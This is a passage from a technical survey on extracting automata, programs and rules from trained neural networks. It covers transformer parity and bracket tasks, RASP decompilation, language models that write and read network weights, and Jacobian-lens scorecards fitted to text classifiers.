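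The transformers did not learn parity, which here meant recognising an odd number of 1s. They were right on 45.8% of the last ten positions of the long strings, no better than guessing. Yet the extraction returned the correct parity machine in two of three runs. On average, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6% of those final positions. The transformers did compute parity on short strings, where the search for counterexamples starts. As the section on trees and code noted, a language model might write the correct parity program for a transformer that gets long strings wrong. L* made the same mistake here without any prior knowledge of parity.

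Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers using only valid strings. One task was to recognise strings made only of 1s, so the training data had no examples of what should happen after a 0. On the last ten positions of the long test strings, these transformers were always wrong. The extracted machine revealed this gap in training, because it had no state for strings that had already broken the rule. It agreed with the transformers on all of those positions, so its fidelity was 100% and its gold accuracy was zero.

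Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. For most of the languages that the transformers had learned, the automaton and the transformer agreed on every test string. For several languages that the transformers had not learned, agreement was between 69% and 76%. Some of these automata had around 30 states, although the correct rule typically needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that the transformers had memorised particular patterns.

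Zhang and colleagues' parity result is harder to interpret. The transformer was right on 50.1% of strings, and the automaton agreed with it on 99.6%. But the automaton was extracted from a recurrent network meant to imitate the transformer, and that network agreed with the transformer on only 49.9%, so the automaton cannot have been faithful to the network. A likely explanation is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer. A program that ignores its input would then have agreed with the transformer about as often, but they do not report that baseline. Adriaensen and Maene object more generally that the states of an automaton extracted this way match the imitator's internal states, which may differ from the transformer's.

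Other researchers have continued to use both internal and external methods. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to extract simpler models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. According to the contest's *Call for participation*, judges would score each extracted model on simplicity and closeness to the original network. The winning team, which included Aichernig, treated each network as a black box and ran tests to find where the extracted model disagreed with it. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies how recurrent networks learn parity, treats each hidden vector as a state and merges states once they become indistinguishable.

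Even an automaton with the right states may not reflect what the network learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a known random process with four hidden states. He sorted the transformers' activations into four clusters and measured the error between the moves among clusters and the true probabilities of moving between states. When the visible symbols made the hidden state easy to infer, the error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 after he shuffled the cluster labels. But an untrained transformer with the same architecture scored 0.120, so most of the apparent state machine came from the input and the architecture. With less informative symbols, training made a clearer difference (0.221, against 0.271 without training), and with the least informative ones the clusters were no better than random labels. The study is small, with five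 training runs per condition, but it gives some support to Thornton's older worry that clusters of activations may only reflect groups in the inputs.

### Simplified transformers on new bracket strings

Any method that sorts activations into regions or clusters discards some of the information in them. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how much this loss matters for new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. At each closing bracket, the transformer had to choose the right type, and the researchers scored only brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

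Other researchers had already written out a simple algorithm that a transformer could use for this task. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `( [ ] { }`, for example, the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is `(`, so a closing bracket here must be `)`. On inspection, the trained transformers seemed to do something similar.

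Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention. Attention gives each position two vectors, a query and a key. The weight that one position gives to another depends on how well the first one's query matches the second one's key. They tried three changes:

- **Projection.** From 1,000 training strings, they calculated the directions along which queries and keys vary most. They kept only a few of these directions and discarded the rest.
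- **Clustering.** They sorted the queries and keys from the same strings into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the weight to the single position with the best match. This change does not depend on any sample of strings.

The rest of the transformer stayed the same, so none of these simplified versions is a program a person could read. But they do test the step of replacing detailed vectors with a few categories, which many extraction methods rely on. A rule such as "look at the last opening bracket at this depth" makes the same kind of replacement.

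One set of test strings kept the sequences of opening and closing brackets from the training data but changed the bracket types. On these strings, the projected version matched the original transformer's choice nearly 100% of the time with as few as four of the 32 dimensions. On strings with new sequences of opening and closing brackets, the original was still almost always right, but the projected version often chose differently. The clustered version showed the same pattern. Someone who tested either simplified version only on familiar sequences would have concluded that it was an almost perfect substitute, and would then have underestimated how well the transformer handles new ones.

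One-hot attention stayed faithful to the original transformers on the new structures, but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On these deeper strings, the original transformers were right about 75% of the time, and the one-hot version was slightly more accurate.

### Why a simplification can lose or gain accuracy

A projection can discard a signal that affects decisions only on new kinds of input. Suppose a network accepts an input when the sum of two internal signals, u and v, is above zero. In the sample, u is 1 or −1 equally often, and v varies independently between −0.1 and 0.1. Almost all of the variation is in u, so a projection to one dimension keeps u and discards v. This changes no decision on the sample, and a larger sample of the same kind would not reveal the loss. But if a new kind of input gives u = 1 and v = −1.5, the sum is −0.5 and the network rejects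 the input, while the simplified version uses only u and accepts it.

Something similar seems to have happened with the brackets. One of the strongest signals in the queries and keys was whether the depth was odd or even. When the simplified versions attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of levels away from the right one, so they had kept this signal but represented the exact depth less precisely. The eight-dimensional projection also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original was often correct. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the transformer may use additional directions for deeper nesting. These would barely vary in a sample without deep strings, so the projection would discard them.

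Adding deep strings to the sample might therefore help. But Friedman and colleagues warn that it may not be enough, because a network can depend on features that it represents weakly on every kind of input. A method that keeps whatever varies most will tend to drop these features regardless of the sample.

One-hot attention improved accuracy by keeping weight off the wrong brackets. On deeply nested strings, the original transformer often gave the most weight to the right bracket but also gave too much to others. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the weight and three brackets of another type get 20% each, the wrong type has 60% in total and may determine the output. One-hot attention avoids this error by giving the right bracket all the weight.

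An extracted rule can improve on its source in the same way. A program that always closes the most recent unmatched bracket is correct at every depth. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) show that programs for bracket languages can be written with operations modelled on a transformer's. But because such a program is always right, it agrees with Friedman and colleagues' transformers only about 75% of the time on the deeper strings and cannot be used to predict when they will fail.

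### Computer code in unseen languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on a more realistic task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then tested the transformers on new Java functions, on Java functions with deeper nesting, and on functions in three other programming languages, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted how often the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original, mostly in cases where the original was right.

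Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, unlike in the bracket task. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also indicates which bracket comes next, so a transformer can still predict correctly when its attention is somewhat less precise.

The gap between Java and the other languages was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which probably depend more on nearby characters. In the most extreme case, simplifying a single head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unseen language. That head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the current characters and copy what followed. Much of this effect is lost in the average over all characters,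 since many are easy to predict without copying.

The gap appears on only some kinds of new input. In other tests, transformers translated short instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. Friedman and colleagues found no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small but consistent one when the sequences were longer than those in training. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part of each at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger differences, which would matter for a program extracted from a complete network because it has to replace every part.

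## Small networks translated back into programs

Researchers have translated every part of some very small networks into programs. Most of these networks had learned a task with an exact rule, such as sorting a list. A few were never trained, because a language model had worked out their weights from a plan.

### Recurrent networks rewritten as Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network on a task and then rewrites it as a Python program without human help. MIPS also looks for formulas that calculate the next state. These can be much shorter than the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted, which list every state separately.

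MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets all 65,536 test cases right. The network's weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs. For example, if we double the weights that produce one entry of the state vector and halve the weights applied to it, the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to find an equivalent network whose state entries interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

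MIPS then examines the state vectors, which form four tight clusters in a network that adds two binary numbers. It treats the clusters as the four combinations of two bits, tries all 24 ways of matching clusters to combinations, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The two bits turn out to be the digit to write and the carry. The network's update rule is now a small table, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce it. For addition, the digit to write is 1 if the number of 1s among the two new digits and the old carry is odd, and the new carry is 1 if that number is at least 2.

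In other networks, the state vectors lie on a regular grid and stand for whole numbers. If the states are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that transform lists of numbers. They counted a task as solved only if the Python program was right in every test case. MIPS solved 32 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that wrote programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43.

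Michaud and colleagues dropped any task on which training did not reach 100% accuracy, so we can't tell whether MIPS would correctly describe a network that had learned the wrong rule. MIPS found no program for 30 of the remaining tasks, even though the network had learned each one and a program had to exist, because the researchers had chosen the rule behind the data.

### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

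Transformers have no state vector to update, so programs for them need different operations. The bracket programs in *Thinking Like Transformers* use RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs in a dialect of RASP from trained transformers. The paper calls this decompiling, after the recovery of source code from compiled software.

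One of their programs comes from a transformer that sorts numbers. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, 9, 10 and 15, one number at a time, and then an end marker. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
s = select(query = token, key = token)   # highest score if key is just above query
a = aggregate(s, token)                  # average the tokens, weighted by score
b = element_wise(a)                      # keep the strongest number; "end" if none stands out
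output b
```

The select operation scores how well each query matches each key, as attention does, but here the queries and keys are tokens. Suppose the transformer has just output 9, so 9 is the query. The key 10 gets the highest score, 15 a lower one, and 4 a very low one.

The aggregate operation turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens. Each token is a list with a 1 in the place for its number and 0s elsewhere, so the average is a list of proportions. Here it is mostly 10, with a little 15. Together, select and aggregate perform the same function as an attention head.

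An element-wise operation transforms each position separately, as a transformer's block of hidden units does. In this program, it turns "mostly 10" into exactly 10. After 15, no key is larger than the query, so the weights spread out, no number stands out in the average, and the operation returns "end".

The comments in the program are a human interpretation of learned numbers. In the transformer, the first line is a table with a score for every pair of numbers, and Huang and colleagues inferred its meaning from the pattern of high and low scores.

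### From millions of lines to three

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer. The first layer's input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An attention score multiplies one such sum by another, so we can expand it like (a + b)(c + d) into four products, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes one select line. Later layers expand the same way but have more terms.

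The obstacle is layer normalisation, a step that divides each vector by a measure of how much its entries vary. This divisor changes with the input, so no fixed table of scores can include it. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing it with a constant leaves the outputs practically unchanged. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program and the transformer give the same outputs on every input.

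The program is exact under this assumption, but it can be enormous. For a transformer with one layer and four attention heads, the program has 56 lines. Each head needs four select lines and two aggregate lines, for 24 in total, and the rest are ten element-wise lines, twenty that turn the results into output scores, and two to finish. Each further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every pair of variables needs its own select line in every head of the next layer. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines, which, like the exact trees for ReLU networks, is far too long to read.

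Most of these lines have almost no effect on the output. Huang and colleagues find them by cutting connections between parts of the transformer, replacing the signal with a constant that carries no information about the input. Each connection gets a gate that can open or close, and a training procedure adjusts all the gates together to keep the output probabilities close to the original transformer's while leaving as few gates open as possible. The procedure prunes whole connections first and expands only the remaining ones into separate lines, which avoids writing out all 16 million.

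Huang and colleagues decompiled two transformers that find the most frequent character in a string. Their translations were 56 lines and 16 million lines long, but both shrank to the same three lines. The program averages all the tokens, uses each character's share as its score, and outputs the character with the highest score. For "banana", ignoring the start and end markers, the shares are 3/6 for a, 2/6 for n and 1/6 for b, so the answer is a.

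Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining learned parts with entries from a library of simple operations, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". It keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the transformer. In the published programs, this worked for 34% of select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores, and 19% of the element-wise ones. A person has to interpret the rest by inspecting tables of learned numbers.

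A program for copying a list that has no repeated tokens consists entirely of library operations. It first stores at each position the token that came just before it. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose stored token matches the one it has just written, and outputs the token at that position. For example, if the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it writes 6 next, because the stored token at the position of the 6 is 23. Researchers had already found this pattern, known as an induction head, in language models and had predicted that transformers would use it for this task.

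The program for balanced brackets of a single type, nested at most four deep, has to work out the depth from averages, using the marker that occurs once, at the start of the string. After the marker and `( ( ( )`, the average contains 3/5 opening brackets, 1/5 closing brackets and 1/5 markers. The program allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of markers. Here it does, because 2/5 is less than 4/5. All three shares have the string's length as their denominator, so the comparison gives the same answer as counting would, however long the string is.

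### How closely the programs match

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the transformer on at least 90% of random inputs up to 150 tokens long. The program matches on an input only if it gives the same output at every position that counts towards the transformer's training. If a task has 100 such positions and disagreements occur independently, the program must agree on about 99.9% of them to pass (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). On average, the programs matched on 95% of inputs.

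This criterion still reveals little about a transformer's mistakes. The two transformers that find the most frequent character were right on 98.4% and 99.7% of the longest strings, so a program could reproduce none of their errors and still easily pass.

All the transformers learned from inputs of at most 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues count a transformer as generalising if it is right on more than 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For each of eight tasks, they trained ten transformers that differed only in their random starting weights.

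| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
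| Copying in reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The ten transformers that find the most frequent character kept seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten translated into the same program. They therefore have something in common that a theory could describe. Ramsey and colleagues had claimed that networks which store the same proposition have nothing like this in common, though these transformers share a procedure rather than a stored proposition.

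No transformer generalised on three other algorithmic tasks (copying strings with repeated symbols, parity, and binary addition), and none could be decompiled. The parity and addition transformers were right on only 93.9% and 50.0% of inputs, respectively, even at the lengths used in training, so they had not fully learned the tasks.

Huang and colleagues also trained transformers on 17 languages that finite automata can recognise. At each position, the transformer had to list every symbol that could come next. The transformer generalised on 14 languages, and the method found a program for nine of them. The method failed on the three languages where the transformer did not generalise.

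### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often implement short RASP programs. They suspect that the others rely on tangled mechanisms for which no short program exists. They regard the failures to find a short program as a finding about transformers, but concede that the method can also miss a program that exists.

As with Network A, a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a program, so a failure could show at most that no short program exists. But most of the failures happened at the first step, when no constant could replace the divisor in layer normalisation. The method stopped there, before searching for a short program, so these failures show only that the divisor matters.

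Better evidence comes from a separate test in which Huang and colleagues pruned the transformers without changing layer normalisation. Most of those that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, as we would expect if their mechanisms were tangled. The test is not conclusive, because it counts connections between the transformer's own parts, and a short program might divide the computation differently.

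They also returned to six transformers that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on much longer ones. This time, the program only had to match each transformer up to that length, and the method succeeded for three of the six. These three had a workable program for short inputs, and the method had failed earlier because of their erratic behaviour on long ones. The new programs don't reproduce that behaviour, so they can't explain it. For the other three, fixing the divisor still reduced the match to nearly zero, even on inputs that the transformers handled almost perfectly.

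The bracket languages show that the method can fail even when a short RASP program for the task exists. It found programs for nesting up to depths 2, 4 and 12, but not 3, although the depth-3 transformer was right on every test string. We can write the missing program by replacing "four times" with "three times" in the program for depth 4. The depth-3 transformer may work differently, however, and depend on the varying divisor.

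Another failure involved strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. Some difficulty was expected in theory, because a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express this rule. Yet a finite automaton can recognise these strings with only two states, by tracking whether the last symbol other than 2 was 0. Whether a task has a short program can therefore depend on the programming language.

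The table of ten transformers per task also includes at least three that generalised but could not be decompiled, and at least three that were decompiled although they did not generalise. Some of these exceptions may have fallen just short of one of the 90% thresholds, which Huang and colleagues say they chose by common sense. Still, generalising and having a short RASP program tend to go together in small transformers. A single failed extraction is weak evidence that a network has no short program.

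### A Breakout network designed from a plan

A network built from a program is a useful test for extraction because the original program is known in advance. Tracr, a tool David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang and colleagues list several projects that then tried to recover the programs. Tracr follows a fixed procedure, but in late 2026 researchers found that a language model could do a similar job from a description of the task.

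According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators announced this result in a blog post on 2 November. They had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra had probably learned to do this from training on people's earlier experiments.

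For *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments over three days. One task was a miniature version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The network takes 600 inputs from a 10 × 10 grid with six channels for different kinds of object. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and chooses one of six moves, so it classifies game states.

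Astra had to write all 20,486 weights and biases in one reply, without running any code. It gave only 815 of them nonzero values and used six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two detect the ball's direction, and the other four calculate where the ball will come down, allowing for bounces. The second layer steers the paddle there. Many of the weights are in the hundreds, so the second layer's units act like on/off switches.

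Goworek and colleagues then asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the network back into Python. Each worked alone, with the weights and the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and all three had an average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

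The programs matched the network on 49,189 game states in a row. If those states were independent, the rule of three would put the disagreement rate below about 0.006%, but successive states of a game are similar, so the real limit is looser. The programs also match the network on boards that could never occur in the game, because the decision units always switch fully on or off, which is further evidence that the programs are exact.

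The models also decompiled three weaker networks, written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5, with scores of 336, 14 and 1. The programs again agreed with the networks in every state tested, including those where the networks made bad moves. Matching a weak player is stronger evidence of extraction than matching a good one, because a language model that simply wrote a sensible Breakout strategy would have disagreed constantly with a network that scores 1.

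These results show that language models can recover a program from a network that another language model designed, but they don't show that the same method works on trained networks. Astra chose the weights to carry out a rule-based plan, so there was a short program to recover. The scores support this explanation, because models could write good Breakout strategies in Python before they could write good networks. Claude Opus 5, released two months before Astra, scored 580 with a Python program and about 31 with a network, while Astra averaged 457 with networks and scored 696 with a program.

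A network trained on Breakout has very different weights from Astra's network. Nearly all of them are non-zero, their median size is 0.08, and none is as large as 9. In Astra's network, the non-zero weights have a median size of 10, and the largest is 1,000. Goworek and colleagues did not have the models decompile a trained Breakout network, so the most useful comparison is missing.

They did ask Astra to describe three networks they had trained on their own games, in a single reply and without Python. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to one of nine holes and hits the mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra identified the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. But it said that the player collected moles by stepping on them and that the network avoided the hitting action. A program based on this description would make the wrong move when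 the player reached the mole. Astra had fewer tools here than in the decompilation test, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training.

### Handwritten digits without a plan

Breakout suits a designed network because a few rules are enough to play it well. To try a task without obvious rules, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The network again had two hidden layers of 32 units. Astra again had one reply and no tools, and it had no access to the images.

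Astra's three networks correctly classified an average of 49.6% of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their first layers detect strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, and their second layers compare these features with several imagined ways of drawing each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s.

A simple template method did much better, classifying 82.0% of the test images correctly. It averages the training images of each digit and assigns a new image to the digit whose average it most resembles. A network with the same architecture as Astra's, trained on 60,000 images, reached 96.7%.

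The gap suggests that some of what the trained network has learned cannot be written as a short program. People can recognise a 9 instantly, but the rules they can state about regions and strokes fail on many real examples. Even the template method is short only if we leave out its data. The procedure takes a few lines of code, but the ten average images contain 7,840 numbers, compared with 26,506 weights and biases in the trained network.

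This is not a proof, for several reasons. Astra worked without seeing any images, while the other two methods learned from them, so part of the gap may come from missing data. Astra also had to express its ideas as weights. In Breakout, its networks scored about a third less than its Python program, and without a Python version of the digit classifier, we don't know how much was lost that way here. We can also conclude little about all possible programs from three attempts by one model. Even a long search without success would not settle the question, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task.

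Extraction would require a program that matches the trained network, including its errors on 3.3% of the images. Nobody attempted this in the digit experiment. Such a program might need to be longer than one that just recognises digits well, because it would also have to reproduce whatever accidents of training cause those errors.

### Language models that calculate with weights

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether a language model could read the weights of a trained network directly and predict its output. The networks were single-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, each of which assigned sequences of four tokens to one of ten classes. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, received the weights as input and learned to predict the transformer's output. Training used new transformers throughout, so the language model could not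 memorise the answers for any one of them.

Qwen learned to multiply a matrix of weights by a vector, the basic operation of any neural network. Its accuracy stayed at chance, roughly 10%, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. But when Kabra and colleagues had it simulate a whole block of hidden units in one pass, accuracy reached only 45%.

They found out why by testing a classifier that ignored the block's weights and used only the vector entering the block. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so that vector already carries much of the information behind the final decision. This classifier was right 45.1% of the time. Qwen had evidently learned the same shortcut and was making little use of the weights it was supposed to read. Without that baseline, 45% accuracy on a ten-class task could have been mistaken for partial success.

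Kabra and colleagues then divided the calculation into five passes. In each pass, Qwen multiplied by one matrix of weights, and ordinary code carried out the remaining steps and passed the results along. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99.0%, but the combined system gives readers no rule to inspect. It repeats the transformer's own multiplications, which a few lines of code could do exactly, and the code sets the order of the steps.

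Practice in simulating networks did not make Qwen better at describing them overall. In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained it to answer questions about weights, such as whether a transformer had unused units. They then used its answers to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen input triggers. A version trained from scratch reached an AUC of 0.81, while one that started from the simulator reached 0.73. The simulator's training improved detection of one kind of backdoor, in which attention carries the trigger's signal to the output, but worsened detection of the other three.

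The method is also far from handling networks of practical size. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in every weight would take too much computation beyond a few million weights, and Qwen has about a thousand times that many. Compressing the weights first might make larger networks feasible, but the researchers have not tested whether compression would preserve the information that matters.

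## Rules over internal signals in text classifiers

A spam filter built from even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, far more than Kabra and colleagues expect their method of reading weights to handle. Fitting rules to activations avoids this problem because it doesn't require translating the weights. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *J-Miner* on classifiers made from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Their rules combine a few yes/no signals, each named after a word. The classifier's activations determine which signals are on, so the classifier has to process a text before the rules can be applied, although Gao and colleagues also trained a smaller network to predict the signals from the text.

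Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of six two-class tasks: recognising spam in text messages, positive sentiment in tweets, positive sentiment in film reviews, formal sentences, toxic online comments and sarcastic headlines. To fine-tune each copy, they continued its training on labelled examples, and then they froze its weights. Each prompt names the task and its two labels, gives the text, and ends with "Decision:". The classifier's answer is whichever label gets the higher score as the next token. For each task, they built the rule from 2,400 texts and tested it on another 600 (1,194 and 300 for spam).

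### Reading words from the middle layers

A transformer's last step scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the final state of the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token. The logit lens applies that matrix to the stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest there. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, explains that this method treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing.

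The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, adds an estimate of what the remaining layers do. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it lists how much each number in the final stream changes when a number in the earlier stream changes slightly. These derivatives vary from text to text, so the lens uses their average. If h is the state at some layer, and U is the vocabulary matrix, then

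J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h, and word scores = U · norm(J h),

where norm is the transformer's final normalisation step. The average covers effects on the current token position and on all later ones. Gao and colleagues calculated J for each classifier from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with the classification tasks.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, a and b, and the remaining layers leave a unchanged and add 2 × ReLU(a) to b. Ignoring normalisation, the score for the word "worse" is the final value of b. For the state (1, 0), the true score is 2. The logit lens uses the current value of b, so it gives a score of 0. The Jacobian lens uses the derivative of the final b with respect to a, averaged over the calibration texts. This derivative is 2 when a is positive and 0 when it is negative. If a is positive in half of the texts, the average is 1, so the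 Jacobian lens gives a score of 1, which is closer to the true score. For the state (−1, 0), the true score is 0. The logit lens correctly gives 0, but the Jacobian lens gives −1 because the average derivative differs from the derivative at this state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses the Jacobian lens mathematically, connects it to the best possible linear readout, and describes how it deviates when the layers are nonlinear or the activations do not follow a normal distribution.

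*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to study whether models recognise dangerous requests, describes the words that come out as content the model could express later in its output, rather than as predictions of the next token. These words don't show that the model uses this content, so *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats the lens as purely descriptive. Anthropic reports that such word-like states affect how its model Claude performs on some tasks, but Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts when the researchers blocked these states. We therefore can't assume that a classifier relies on the words the lens finds in it.

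### From words to a rule

J-Miner applies the lens only to the text being classified. At each token, it keeps the three highest-scoring words from each of the last ten of the model's 24 layers. (In the final layer, it applies the vocabulary matrix directly.) A ten-token tweet can produce up to 300 words, though many will be repeats. J-Miner removes the class labels and related words, such as "toxic" or "sentiment", because they might give the classifier's answer.

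Each remaining word becomes one signal. The signal is on if the word appeared at any position in any of these layers, and off otherwise. J-Miner drops signals that are on for fewer than 3% of the construction texts and ranks the rest by their trigger-rate gap,

Δ = |π₁ − π₀|,

where π₁ is the share of texts in one class for which the signal is on, and π₀ is the share in the other. The classes are the ones that the classifier assigned, not the dataset's labels. Suppose the signal "click" is on for 70% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others. The gap is 0.6. A rule that answers "spam" whenever "click" is on would match the classifier on 70% of one class and 90% of the other, or 80% on average. Gao and colleagues prove that ½ + Δ/2 is always the best such average that a rule with only this signal can reach.

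J-Miner takes the top 16 signals and fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's decisions. One is a Boolean rule with at most five conditions, joined by AND and OR, where each condition says that a certain signal is on or off. The other is a scorecard,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆,

where each c is 1 if its signal is on and 0 if it is off. The rule answers "yes" when z is above zero. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting weighted sums to yes-or-no data, supplies the 16 weights and the constant b. The constant decides the answer when no signal is on. In the spam and toxicity scorecards it is negative, so a text is neither spam nor toxic until some signal counts against it.

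The classifier called one tweet, "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", negative. The lens found "bad", "worse" and "amazing", among other words, in the classifier's activations, although only "bad" is in the tweet. It found "amazing" at the token for "soooo". In the scorecard, "amazing" raises z, but "bad" and "worse" lower it by more. The total is −2.255, so the scorecard returns "negative". The Boolean rule for this task returns "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both off, so it also returns "negative". A reader can see exactly which signals produced each rule's answer.

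### How often the rules match

The table gives each rule's fidelity on the test texts. The word rule is a scorecard fitted in the same way to 16 words that occur in the text. Gao and colleagues chose those words by their trigger-rate gaps too, and required each to occur in at least 3% of the construction texts.

| | Classifier's gold accuracy | Most common answer | Word rule | One signal | Boolean rule, five conditions | Scorecard, 16 signals |
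|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
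| Mean | 92.0% | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

A single signal does better on average than 16 literal words, and the Boolean rules lose only about three points compared with the scorecards. The exception is sarcasm, where one signal is hardly better than always giving the classifier's most common answer, and the full scorecard still disagrees with the classifier on a quarter of the headlines. Allowing 64 signals raises fidelity on sarcasm to 82.8%. On toxicity, fidelity rises only from 90.5% to 90.8%, so the remaining disagreements there don't come from having too few signals of this kind. They may arise because a signal records only that a word turned up somewhere, not where, how often or how strongly.

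The word rule is a weak baseline, especially for toxicity. Most insults probably occur in fewer than 3% of comments, so the rule has to rely on common words that are poor predictors of toxicity. The lens can turn many different insults into one signal, such as "hate", but this advantage comes from the classifier, which has already learned what the rare words have in common. A fairer comparison might give the word rule several hundred words or let it group synonyms.

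Gao and colleagues also tried three tasks with more than two classes. For two sets of requests to a voice assistant, with three and seven possible intentions, the scorecards matched the classifier on 99.3% and 86.3% of texts, compared with 98.0% and 81.7% for the word rules. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, the scorecard matched the classifier on 66.0% of posts, hardly better than the word rule's 65.3%. All 16 signals were off for 134 of the 600 posts, so the scorecard gave them all the same answer. The classifier was right on only 62.2% of the posts, and its decisions may be harder to summarise when it has learned the task badly.

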